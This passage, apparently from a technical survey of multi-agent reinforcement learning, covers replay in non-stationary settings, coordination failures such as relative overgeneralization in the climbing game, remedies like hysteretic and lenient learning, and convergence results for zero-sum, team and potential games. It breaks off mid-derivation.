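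Agents without replay did poorly in every setting, and agents with ordinary, uncorrected replay outperformed them each time. This is surprising because the paper opens by calling learning from such a memory seemingly "hopeless". The agents without replay probably overfitted to their own recent behavior once they stopped exploring much, so in these battles too little variety in the data did more harm than outdated data.

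With feed-forward networks, fingerprints performed much better than ordinary replay, and importance weights performed slightly better. Combining the two gave no further benefit. The weights became less effective late in training, when the policies were almost deterministic. By then, most old transitions involved actions that the partners now took only when exploring, so those transitions had weights of at most about the exploration rate, and few transitions had much influence on learning.

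The repairs helped recurrent networks less. Neither improved them in the three-against-three battles, and only fingerprints did with five against five. A recurrent network can partly infer the age of an episode from the episode itself, since teammates that move at random must be early in training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by predicting the exploration rate fairly accurately from the network's internal state, even when it had trained without fingerprints.

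Fingerprints worked here because all the agents trained together on one schedule, so the iteration number indicated how good the partners were. The same number would reveal little about a human partner or an agent someone else had trained. A fingerprint also records only when an experience occurred. The agent can't use it to predict how its own actions will change what its partners learn next, so it addresses drift but not the dependence on past actions.

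*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommended fingerprints in 2026, while noting that they only partially identify the source of the data. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) instead proposes choosing transitions for replay by how far the environment has changed since the agent stored them. A large error in a value estimate can come from a change in the environment or from the agent's own updates, and earlier methods for choosing transitions did not separate the two. The new method improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods on four simulated-robot tasks, but the changes in those tasks did not come from learning partners.

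### How long learned structure lasts

These repairs help an agent use old data, but they do not show how soon its knowledge will become outdated. Malenfant derives a minimum lifetime for one kind of knowledge, the patterns that successful attempts share. In a task with a locked door, for example, nearly every success might include finding the key, reaching the door and opening it, in that order. The coverage of a pattern is the fraction of successful attempts that contain it. While coverage is high, an agent can concentrate on plans that contain the pattern.

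The derivation assumes that the partner keeps its policy fixed during each episode and updates it between episodes. With a learning rate of η, each update changes the partner's policy by at most cη, where c is a constant and the change is the quantity D from the previous section. After E updates, the total change is at most cηE. If an episode has at most L steps, the probability of any set of trajectories then changes by at most LcηE. Coverage counts only successful attempts, so this figure must be divided by p₀, the initial probability of success. If coverage starts at a margin m above the level the agent needs, it stays at or above that level for at least

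E* = m p₀ / (c η L)

updates, rounded down. Halving the partner's learning rate therefore doubles the guaranteed lifetime. Success rates matter because if only one attempt in ten succeeds, a shift of one percentage point across all attempts can amount to a tenth of the successes.

The guarantee can be very short. With a margin of 0.1, a success probability of 0.5, 10 steps per episode and a policy change of at most 0.001 per update, it covers only 5 updates. It is also only a minimum, since the pattern may last forever if the partner stops learning. To also get a maximum, Malenfant assumes that the partner's updates keep reducing coverage at some minimum average rate, and adds conditions on smoothness and step size. The pattern's lifetime is then proportional to 1/η, up to constant factors.

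Those factors can be large. In one of his examples, a partner chooses between two routes to the goal and gradually learns to prefer the one that lacks the pattern. Suppose the partner's reward is 1 higher on that route, the learning rate is 0.01, and coverage starts at 0.9 and must stay at or above 0.8. His formulas then place the end of the pattern's lifetime between updates 81 and 2,470. Calculating the partner's updates directly places it at about update 680.

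Malenfant tested the inverse relationship in a simulated corridor with two routes. One route works only while the partner holds a switch. The other opens only when the partner clears a rock, and clearing it closes the first route for the rest of the episode. The partner started by holding the switch and learned by a policy-gradient method. The focal agent's policy was fixed, so any change in coverage had to come from the partner. The table shows the number of updates before coverage fell below the required level, averaged over 10 runs per learning rate.

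| Partner's learning rate | Updates until coverage fell too low | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 127.9 | 32.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.9 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 38.4 |

The last column is nearly constant except at the highest learning rate, so below that rate lifetime is nearly inversely proportional to the learning rate. At the highest rate, a single update is a large part of the lifetime.

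The tolerance for exceptions was essential. A pattern that had to appear in every success stopped qualifying when the partner cleared the rock with a probability of only 0.0002, while a pattern that had to appear in 90% of successes qualified until the probability reached about 0.013. In another experiment, both agents were Q-learners, and the partner had no reward of its own to make it prefer either route. The preferred route changed about 126 times on average over 8,000 episodes, and only the start and the goal were common to successes throughout. When the partner's policy was fixed, the patterns did not change.

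The bound depends on the partner's policy changing gradually, but agent 2's policy in the two-state game changes abruptly. Agent 2 always takes its higher-valued action, so it goes from always playing 1 to never playing it in one update. D is then 1, and the guaranteed lifetime is zero. The theory also requires the focal agent to observe the full state, including any memory the partner has.

Even an intact pattern may stop being useful. When Malenfant lowered the partner's probability of holding the switch from 1 to 0.05, every success still followed the same steps, but the success rate of a fixed plan built on those steps fell from 100% to 10%. An agent that monitored only the pattern would have missed this drop.

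Malenfant also tested whether falling coverage can warn that performance is about to collapse. Two preregistered experiments, each with 64 runs, supported the idea. One used a controller whose actuator weakened from time to time, and the other used an image classifier that encountered misleading visual cues. He scored the warnings by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a signal ranks upcoming failures above false alarms. In the controller experiment, coverage-based warnings scored 0.592, and warnings based on falling reward scored 0.355. In the classifier experiment, coverage-based warnings scored 0.384, and a measure of reliance on the cues scored 0.345. But neither experiment included another agent, and the changes followed schedules that the learner could not influence.

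The evidence from learning partners is weaker. In a version of level-based foraging with eight pairs of agents, the preregistered warning signal, the level of coverage, scored 0.526, while a signal based on falling reward scored 0.743. After seeing this, Malenfant switched to the recent decline in coverage, which scored 0.971 on the same eight pairs. He calls this second result exploratory and says it needs confirmation on new pairs.

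## Coordination failures in teams of independent learners

Agents that receive the same reward have no conflict of interest, but they can still settle on a joint action that gives them all a lower reward than another would. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrated this with the climbing game. In each round, two agents choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell of the payoff table.

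| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to play a. Both playing b is also an equilibrium, because either agent would lose by switching alone.

Early in training, agents choose mostly at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate what agent 1's actions are worth on average if agent 2 plays all three with equal probability:

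a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33

b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67

c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

An independent learner estimates these averages, so it ranks a last. The estimates are correct, since c is the best response to a random partner. But agent 2 learns the same way, and its averages also favor c. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this problem relative overgeneralization. Agents come to prefer an action that does tolerably well with any partner action over one that does best with the right partner action.

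The best outcome is stable once the agents reach it. If agent 2 plays a but picks a random action 10% of the time, a is worth 9.27 to agent 1 and c only 0.17. But the best outcome is hard to reach from random play.

### Claus and Boutilier's experiments

In the run of the climbing game that Claus and Boutilier plotted, both agents first settled on c, for a reward of 5. Agent 1 then discovered that b gave a reward of 6 while agent 2 played c. Agent 2 followed by switching to b, which raised the reward to 7, and the agents stayed there. To reach the reward of 11, both would have to switch to a together, and an agent that tries a alone receives −30. If agent 2 switches back and forth between a and b, it has to play a more than 73% of the time before a becomes agent 1's best action.

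Claus and Boutilier prove that independent and joint-action learners both end up at an equilibrium in repeated team games like this one. Besides the usual conditions on learning rates, the proof requires agents to keep trying every action while exploring less and less. That equilibrium may be the one worth 7.

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners on the matching game from earlier sections, which pays 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Both used Boltzmann exploration, which picks higher-valued actions more often and becomes greedier as a parameter called the temperature falls. Over 100 trials of 50 rounds, both kinds of learner coordinated quickly, and the joint-action learners were only slightly ahead, even though they store a separate value for each cell.

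The gain was small because a joint-action learner acts on an average of its values, weighted by its partner's past choices, and an independent learner stores nearly the same average directly. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner can have exact estimates of all nine rewards and still choose c after a period of random play.

Keeping a record of its partner's actions can even slow a learner down. When agent 1 moves from c to b, agent 2 expects to gain by following only if the probability p it assigns to b satisfies 7p > 5 + p, or p > 5/6. If agent 2 has seen c 100 times, it must see b more than 500 times before it switches. Claus and Boutilier mention that limiting the record to recent rounds helped in initial experiments.

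Joint-action learners benefit more from their extra information if they use it to decide what to explore. Claus and Boutilier tested this on the penalty game, in which both agents receive 10 if both play a or both play c, 2 if both play b, and a penalty k if one plays a and the other c. All other combinations give 0. With k = −10, ordinary exploration sometimes led to a reward of 10 and sometimes to 2.

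Agents that valued each action by its best outcome did poorly, because they ignored which of the two good outcomes their partner was aiming for. Two other methods reached 10 every time. One multiplied the best outcome by the estimated chance that the partner would choose the action needed to reach it, and the other averaged the best outcome with the expected value. Claus and Boutilier describe these experiments as preliminary.

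### Exploration, equilibrium choice and credit

Several different problems can keep independent learners from coordinating, in addition to the drift and dependence on past actions that the previous section described.

A partner's exploration can make a good action look bad. In the penalty game, action a has a lower average reward than action b against a partner that chooses uniformly at random whenever the penalty k is below −8. With k = −100, the averages are −30 for a and 0.67 for b, and Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that the learners would converge to the joint action with a reward of 2.

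Matignon and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on how exploration declined. They started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a constant after every round. With k = −100, independent Q-learners found a best joint action in 0% of runs when the constant was 0.9, 96.6% when it was 0.997, and 73.4% when it was 0.998. Their best-tuned learners also used a learning rate of 0.9, so each table entry mostly reflected the latest reward instead of an average. This may have limited the damage from early penalties.

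Exploration causes more trouble in larger teams. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

When each agent independently takes a random action with probability ε = 0.05, the chance that at least one does so on a given step is about 10% for 2 agents and 64% for 20. An agent that reacts quickly to a teammate's random action may change its policy, and the others then have to adapt.

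Even without penalties, agents may have to choose between equally good equilibria. In the matching game, an independent learner whose partner acts randomly values both actions at 5. Chance differences in experience eventually make each agent prefer one action, but not necessarily the same one. In the penalty game, a and c are each part of a best joint action, but only two of their four combinations give a reward of 10.

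A shared reward also doesn't show how much each agent contributed to it. Suppose each of 101 agents adds either 0 or 1 to the team's reward, and 100 of them choose at random. The remaining agent always raises the reward by 1 when it contributes, but the total from the others varies with a standard deviation of 5. This noise averages out over many rounds, so it slows learning but doesn't bias it. In the climbing game, by contrast, more data from a random partner only make an agent more certain that action a is the worst.

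Designers can reduce the credit problem by giving each agent a reward that depends more on its own actions but still rises whenever the team's reward does. The section on centralized training covers two other ways to assign credit, centralized critics and value decomposition.

Large teams sometimes learn despite this problem. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 actuators, each controlled by an independent learner, that had to push an object to a goal. At most 16 actuators could affect the object at any step, and the rest received the same reward whatever they did. After 300 trials, ordinary independent Q-learning needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, compared with a minimum of 3 when every actuator works as intended. Each agent explored with a probability of only 0.0005, but with 270 agents there was still a 13% chance that at least one agent explored at any given step.

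### Keeping the best outcome

Several methods reduce these failures without showing agents their partners' actions. The simplest is distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced. Each agent assumes that its partners will eventually do their part, so it raises a value when it sees a better outcome and never lowers one:

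Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max [ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ]

The entries start at or below the lowest possible value. In the climbing game, agent 1's entries become 11, 7 and 5, agent 2's become 11, 7 and 6, and both agents choose action a. A partner's exploration can no longer lower an entry.

To choose between equally good equilibria, each agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest value. In the penalty game, both agents receive their first reward of 10 in the same round, so each adopts the action it has just played. If they later receive 10 for a different pair of actions, the values are tied and neither agent switches.

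Distributed Q-learning provably finds an optimal joint policy in any team game with deterministic rewards and transitions. When rewards are random, an agent overestimates actions that once gave a high reward by chance. Suppose that when both agents play b in the climbing game, the reward is 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but each agent's entry for b rises to 14 the first time they receive that reward and stays there, above the 11 for a.

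### Discounting bad outcomes

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, reduces the weight of bad outcomes instead of ignoring them. The agent first calculates the usual difference between the new estimate and the old one:

δ = r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

It then uses a different learning rate for increases and decreases:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αδ if δ ≥ 0

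Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + βδ if δ < 0

Here α is larger than β. Equal rates would give ordinary Q-learning, and β = 0 would mean that values never fall.

One can work out roughly where the entries settle in the climbing game by balancing the expected increases against the expected decreases. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a random partner, the entry for a satisfies

10 (11 − Q) = Q + (Q + 30)

which gives 6.67. The corresponding values for b and c are 4.76 and 4.17, so agent 1 now ranks a first. Agent 2 does too. But with β = 0.05, agent 1's entry for a settles at −1.6 and its entry for c at 2.5, and the original problem returns. The right β depends on how much the partners explore, which an independent learner cannot observe.

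Random rewards affect this method less than they affect distributed Q-learning, but they still inflate some values. If the reward when both agents play b is either 14 or 0, agent 1's value for action b settles at 6.13 instead of 4.76. Its value for action a is 6.67, close enough that ordinary fluctuations could reverse the ranking.

Matignon and colleagues tested these methods on several versions of the climbing game, with exploration tuned separately for each method. They also tested recursive FMQ, which sets an action's value between its average and maximum reward according to how often the agent receives that maximum. The table shows the percentage of 500 runs that found the best joint action.

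| Method | Fixed rewards | Random reward when both play b | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ did best but works only in games with a single state. In a larger test, two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey together, with penalties for colliding or attacking alone. By the end of training, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed Q-learners about 25. The distributed Q-learners also incurred nearly twice as many penalties, because they ignore penalties for an action once it has led to a better outcome. Ordinary Q-learners made the fewest captures but incurred the fewest penalties.

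Lenient learning starts out optimistic and gradually becomes realistic. In Wei and Luke's version, each action in each state has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from an outcome at least as good as its current estimate. It learns from a worse one only with probability

1 − exp(−1 / (θT))

where the designer sets θ. With θ = 1, the agent initially accepts 2% of bad outcomes. After it has chosen the action about 780 times, T has fallen to 1 and the agent accepts 63% of them.

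This schedule assumes that early failures are mostly due to partners' exploration and that the partners will have settled on stable behavior by the time leniency ends. If leniency ends too early, the agent again averages rewards over its partners' random actions. If it ends too late, lucky rewards keep the agent's value estimates too high for longer. Wei and Luke tuned θ for each game, choosing 10 million for the climbing game with fixed rewards and 10 for the version in which all rewards are random. An agent therefore reached the 63% level after choosing an action about 4,000 times in the first game and 1,240 times in the second.

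In games with many states, agents usually visit early states most often, so leniency there could end before they learn what later states are worth. Wei and Luke therefore mix some of the next state's temperature into the current state's. Across twelve test games, their method was in the top group more often than any of the six alternatives. But none of the methods completely solved the version of the climbing game in which all rewards are random.

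### Idealized transitions

Distributed, hysteretic and lenient learners change how an agent responds to good and bad outcomes. Jiang and Lu, in *I2Q*, instead change the transitions from which it learns. For each of its own actions, the agent considers what would happen if its partners gave the best possible reply. Write a*₋ᵢ for that reply, which depends on s and aᵢ. The idealized transition function is

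T*ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

An independent learner can use the transitions that would occur if its partners always responded optimally to its action. These transitions do not depend on what the partners are currently doing, so they stay the same while the partners learn. Q-learning with these transitions gives each action the value of the best joint action that includes it. If there is only one optimal joint policy, each agent finds its own part of that policy.

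The agent cannot see its partners' actions, so it has to find their best replies indirectly. It first learns a value for each pair of consecutive states:

U(s, s′) = r + γ max U(s′, s″)

The maximum runs over the states s″ that can follow s′. Because this equation contains no actions, experience with partners' old policies remains valid in a deterministic environment. For each of its own actions, the agent assumes that the partners' best reply leads to the observed next state with the highest U. This requires the reward to depend only on the current and next states, so in the climbing game the next state would have to record which cell the agents reached.

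When the state space is large, a neural network predicts the best next state. It is trained to predict states that have a high U and are close to next states the agent has observed. Jiang and Lu found that too little weight on U left the agents at poor solutions, while too much made the network predict states the agents could not reach.

If several joint policies are optimal, the agents can add the same small, fixed random bonus to their rewards to break the tie. The assumption of a deterministic environment is harder to avoid. If a state follows only by luck, the agent may still treat it as the result of good teamwork. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error in Q by the largest value, over states and actions, of

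(R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ) × (1 − p) / (1 − γp)

where p is the probability that the favorable state follows when the partners reply optimally. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 9% of the whole possible range of returns when p is 0.99, but 53% when p is 0.9. It therefore guarantees little unless the environment is nearly deterministic.

I2Q tolerated some noise in tests. Agents moved along a line by up to 0.1 per step and received the highest reward when all of them were at the center. A wide region with no reward separated the center from places with a lower reward. Without noise, I2Q reached the center with 2 to 5 agents, while independent and hysteretic learners always got stuck at the lower reward. With three agents, I2Q still reliably avoided getting stuck there when random movements of up to 0.03 affected each step, but it was no longer reliable when they reached 0.04 or 0.05.

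In randomly generated two-agent games, more exploration made I2Q learn faster and independent Q-learning perform worse. Exploration helps I2Q because it reveals more state pairs, and the partners' random actions do not lower the values of those pairs. But Jiang and Lu acknowledge that decentralized methods may still do worse than centralized training on some benchmarks.

### Coordination across grid sizes and densities

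These repairs target known problems in small games. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) tested where ordinary independent Q-learning succeeds without them by varying the size of a grid and the fraction of it that agents occupied. The grids had sides of 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells, and the number of agents ranged from about 3% to 50% of the number of cells. The 19 combinations had from 2 to 288 agents, and each had 50 training runs of up to 1,500 episodes.

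All agents had to reach a single goal, and an episode counted as a success only if everyone arrived. The rewards appear to have been individual, since an agent lost 0.005 per step and gained 1 on arrival. The agents shared one neural network and one replay memory, and each agent's input included a label identifying it. They were independent in that they used no joint-action values, but less independent than the learners in the climbing game.

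Yamaguchi classified the combinations by success rate and by a stability score based on how much the errors in the agents' value estimates varied. The results fell into three regimes:

- On small, sparsely occupied grids, success and stability were both high.
- In a fragile region, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered.
- On larger or more crowded grids, the agents jammed or moved without coordination, and success was near zero.

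The number of agents alone does not determine how well they coordinate. Coordination improved steadily with 16 agents on a 16×16 grid but kept breaking down with 18 agents on a 24×24 grid. Yamaguchi attributes the difference to a competition between synchronization, in which agents arrive at similar times, and drift in each agent's induced transition probabilities. In the fragile region, drift repeatedly disrupts synchronization. At high densities, noisy network updates become the main problem.

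The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. High success occurred only when arrival times were close together, but agents that arrive close together are also more likely to all arrive before time runs out. The stability score is only an indirect measure of drift, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text reports less stability on larger grids, while the appendix reports that errors varied less there, which would mean more stability. The borders between regimes are also relative, since Yamaguchi set the thresholds at the 60th percentile of the 19 combinations.

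Crowding may also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to learning. The study includes no centrally trained team for comparison, so it is unclear how much success was possible at each density. Episodes could end once the total reward reached 0.8 per agent. If the same rule applied during evaluation, an episode with a large team could have ended before the last agents arrived and been counted as a failure.

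Yamaguchi also ran an experiment without the identity labels on the two smaller grid sizes. Success no longer varied with density, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift. The experiment suggests that agents need a way to take on different roles. But agents with identical policies still update those policies during training, so each agent's environment can drift even without the labels.

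## Convergence guarantees and their limits

The independent learners in the climbing game converged, but to a poor outcome. In other games, independent learners may never stop changing their policies. Researchers have proved convergence for several classes of games, often for methods that control when or how fast the agents learn. There is also strong evidence that no efficient method works in every game.

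### Games in which players take turns

The easiest case is a finite game of perfect information, such as tic-tac-toe, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. According to *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, single-agent algorithms work unchanged here. A learner can treat its opponent as part of the environment even if the opponent is learning too.

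Reasoning backward from the end of the game shows why. Suppose agent 1 can either stop, which gives both agents 0, or continue, which lets agent 2 choose between taking 5 from agent 1 and giving 5 to it. Nobody moves after agent 2, so the rewards for its two moves depend only on the rules, and it learns to take the 5. Once it does so reliably, agent 1 also faces a fixed environment and learns to stop. In a longer game, the agents' choices settle at the last moves first and then at earlier ones, provided that the agents try every move often enough and gradually stop exploring.

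The textbook attributes convergence to a unique equilibrium, which exists only under some conditions. In a two-player zero-sum game, each position has a unique value even if several moves are equally good. With other reward functions, a player who is indifferent between two final moves may keep alternating between them, so the environment keeps changing for the player who moves before it.

An opponent can also mislead a learner by playing badly on purpose. Suppose agent 2 gives agent 1 5 points each time agent 1 continues, until agent 1 values continuing at 5, and then starts taking 5 points instead. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1 loses seven times before it learns to stop.

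Backward reasoning fails if play can return to an earlier position. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) cites a 1990 result by Anne Condon about zero-sum games in which only one player moves in each state. If both players keep switching to best responses at the same time, they can cycle forever, even if each knows its exact Q-values against the other's current policy. Their policies converge if one player improves its policy step by step while the other computes a best response to each new policy.

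### Gradient learners in matching pennies

When players move simultaneously, even a game with one state can produce cycles. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. If player 1 shows heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, player 1's expected reward is

(2x − 1)(2y − 1)

and player 2's is the negative of that. The only equilibrium is x = y = 1/2.

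Suppose both players learn by gradient ascent, and write u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2 for their distances from the equilibrium. With a learning rate of η, each round of learning changes these distances as follows:

u ← u + 4ηv

v ← v − 4ηu

Both updates use the old values. If player 1 shows heads too often, player 2 moves toward tails. Player 1 then moves toward tails, player 2 moves back toward heads, and the strategies keep cycling around the equilibrium.

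Each update multiplies u² + v² by 1 + 16η², so the players also drift outward. With η = 0.025 and a start at x = 0.7 and y = 0.5, one lap takes about 63 updates and increases the distance from the equilibrium from 0.2 to about 0.27. After about three laps, the probabilities reach 0 and 1, and the players keep circling at the edge. Smaller learning rates reduce the outward drift, but the players still circle.

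Each player's update would be an improvement if the other player's policy stayed fixed. The average of the policies over a lap is close to the equilibrium, but the policies in use at any moment may be easy to exploit. For example, if a player has x = 0.7, the opponent can win an average of 0.4 per round by always showing tails. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that averaging works in one-state zero-sum games because of a property called convexity, which games with several states generally lack. In those games, a player's policy in one state also affects how often play reaches the other states.

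Fictitious play, an older learning rule, has a similar property. Each player estimates its opponent's strategy from past actions, as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners did, and plays a best response as if that strategy were fixed. *Independent learning in stochastic games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) reviews proofs that when players repeat the same one-shot game, their estimates converge to an equilibrium if the game is two-player zero-sum or gives them identical rewards. The assumption of a fixed opponent is false during learning, but it does not prevent convergence in these games. Shapley found another game in which fictitious play never converges.

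The extragradient method is one way to stop the circling. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the resulting policies, and then apply those gradients to the original policies. In the example above, this reduces the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.5% per update, whereas ordinary gradient steps increase it by 0.5%. The method also converged in Daskalakis and colleagues' experiments with small stochastic games, but they could not prove that it always does.

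### Learning at different speeds

Daskalakis and colleagues proved convergence for two-player zero-sum stochastic games in which one player learns much more slowly than the other. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The fast player can find a near-best response before the slow player's policy changes much, so the slow player improves its return against a near-worst-case opponent.

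In matching pennies, suppose player 2 always plays an exact best response and player 1 starts at x = 0.7. Player 2 shows tails, so each update with η = 0.025 lowers x by 0.05. After four updates, x reaches 0.5 and then stays within 0.05 of that value, while player 2's policy keeps jumping between heads and tails.

The theorem covers only the slow player. A policy picked at random from that player's whole run has an expected worst-case return within ε of the best possible. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game and a measure of how hard some states are to reach.

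The proof uses extremely small learning rates, proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε⁶ for the fast one. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, the fast player learns about 32,000 times as fast as the slow one. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize these figures. A more basic limitation is that the players must agree in advance on who will be slow, though they need no other information about each other.

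Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed the need for this agreement by giving each player two speeds. Both players follow the same rule. They keep a value q(s, a) for each of their own actions, which changes quickly, and a value v(s) for each state, which changes slowly:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α / π(a | s)) [ r + γv(s′) − q(s, a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) − v(s) ]

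The policy π gives higher probability to actions with higher q-values, using the temperature rule from the previous section. The step size is α divided by the action's probability, capped at 1, so rarely chosen actions get larger updates. An action with a probability of 0.1 gets a tenth as many updates as one the player always chooses, but each update is ten times as large.

An action's value can change because the opponent behaves differently in the current state or because future states become worth more or less. Updating v more slowly than q separates these two causes, since the value of the future stays nearly constant while q adjusts to the opponent. Each state then resembles a one-shot zero-sum game that the players repeat, and this kind of learning converges in such games.

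Sayin and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values and that weighted averages of the players' policies converge to an equilibrium. A player can use the rule without knowing that it has an opponent. If only one player uses the rule and the opponent's policy converges, that player approaches a best response.

The proof assumes that play can reach any state from any other, whatever the players do. Under the weaker assumption that some sequence of actions connects each pair of states, the players still end up near the equilibrium, at a distance that depends on how much randomness remains in their policies. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. In the simulations, after c visits to a state, α was 1/c^0.9 and β was 1/c, so even after a million visits the q-values were learning only four times as fast as the state values.

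Even when averages converge, the policies in use may not. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the policies in use also converge for another pair of identical, independent learners. The error is the most the two players could gain in total by switching to best responses. Up to logarithmic factors, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(1/4) after t steps, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps. The previous best rate for the same setting was slightly worse than 1/t^(1/9), so halving that bound takes more than 512 times as many.

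Zhang's learners also update their estimates of future reward only after every state has occurred at least once since the last update, so that the policy in a rarely visited state has a chance to adjust. The theorem assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below a single finite bound, whatever policies the two players use. A game in which a move can lead to a permanent dead end does not satisfy this assumption.

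### Freezing policies and taking turns to learn

The other way to limit non-stationarity is to hold the agents' policies fixed while they learn. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide learning into phases. During a phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed apart from random exploration, so each faces a fixed induced MDP and can run ordinary Q-learning. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is not a best response may switch to one.

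The agents must sometimes keep their current policies instead of switching to a best response. In the matching game, suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B. If both switch to their best responses, agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A, and they can keep mismatching forever. If each agent instead keeps its policy with probability 1/2, exactly one switches with probability 1/2 in each phase, so they need two phases on average to match.

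Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence to an equilibrium for weakly acyclic games. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best responses leads to a deterministic equilibrium. All team games have this property, but matching pennies does not because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

The method does not guarantee a good equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* notes that it may miss the best joint policy even when all agents have the same interests. If both agents in the climbing game play b, for example, neither has a reason to switch. Freezing also requires some coordination, because the agents must begin and end their phases together.

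*Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents MA2QL, a method in which all agents interact but take turns learning, one at a time. It differs from independent Q-learning, where every agent updates after each round of interaction, by swapping two lines of code.

Convergence is simple to prove in a team game where agents take turns learning. The agent whose turn it is faces a fixed MDP, so it can improve its return. Since all agents have the same reward, everyone's return improves. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvements must eventually stop, and at that point no agent can do better by changing its policy alone.

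The agents only need to solve each MDP approximately. Su and colleagues calculate how many rounds of updates to the whole Q-table bring every entry within ε of its correct value. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes 73 rounds. The theorem also assumes that each state has a single best action, and adding a little random noise to the rewards can ensure this.

MA2QL outperformed independent Q-learning on simulated robots, StarCraft battles and other cooperative tasks. However, the neural-network version keeps transitions from earlier turns in its replay memory, so the convergence proof does not cover it. The proof also depends on the shared reward. In matching pennies, if both players started with heads, player 2 would switch to tails, then player 1 would switch to tails, then player 2 would return to heads, then player 1 would do the same, and the cycle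 would repeat.

### Markov potential games

Gradient learners need neither different speeds nor frozen policies if a single function tracks every agent's incentives. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) studies games that have such a function, called a potential. When one agent changes its policy and the others do not, the potential Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected return:

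Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

In a team game, the shared return is a potential. A game in which agents have different rewards can also have one. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads, and a trip on either road takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. Each road adds 10 to a sum for its first car, 20 for its second and 30 for its third. With all three drivers on one road, the sum is 60. If one of them moves to the empty road, the sum falls by 20 to 40, and that driver's trip also falls by 20 minutes, from 30 to 10. The negative of the sum is therefore a potential.

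Matching pennies has no potential. The player who switches gains 2 at each of the four switches above, so a potential would have to rise by 8 in total and also return to its starting value.

A potential function Φ makes independent gradient learning work because each agent's gradient equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that agent's policy. When all agents update at once, they jointly take one gradient step on Φ, just as a central optimizer would. With small enough learning rates, Φ rises until the agents reach a point where no small change helps any of them.

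If no agent can gain by a small change to its own policy, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. With the other agents fixed, each agent faces its induced MDP, and in an MDP that meets this condition, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, call this property gradient domination. Because of it, gradient learners in these games cannot get stuck at a point where one agent could gain by a large change to its policy.

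They can still get stuck at a point that only a joint change would improve. Suppose two agents receive 10 if both play A, 2 if both play B, and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 plays A with probability y, the gradient for agent 1's probability of playing A is

10y − 2(1 − y) = 12y − 2

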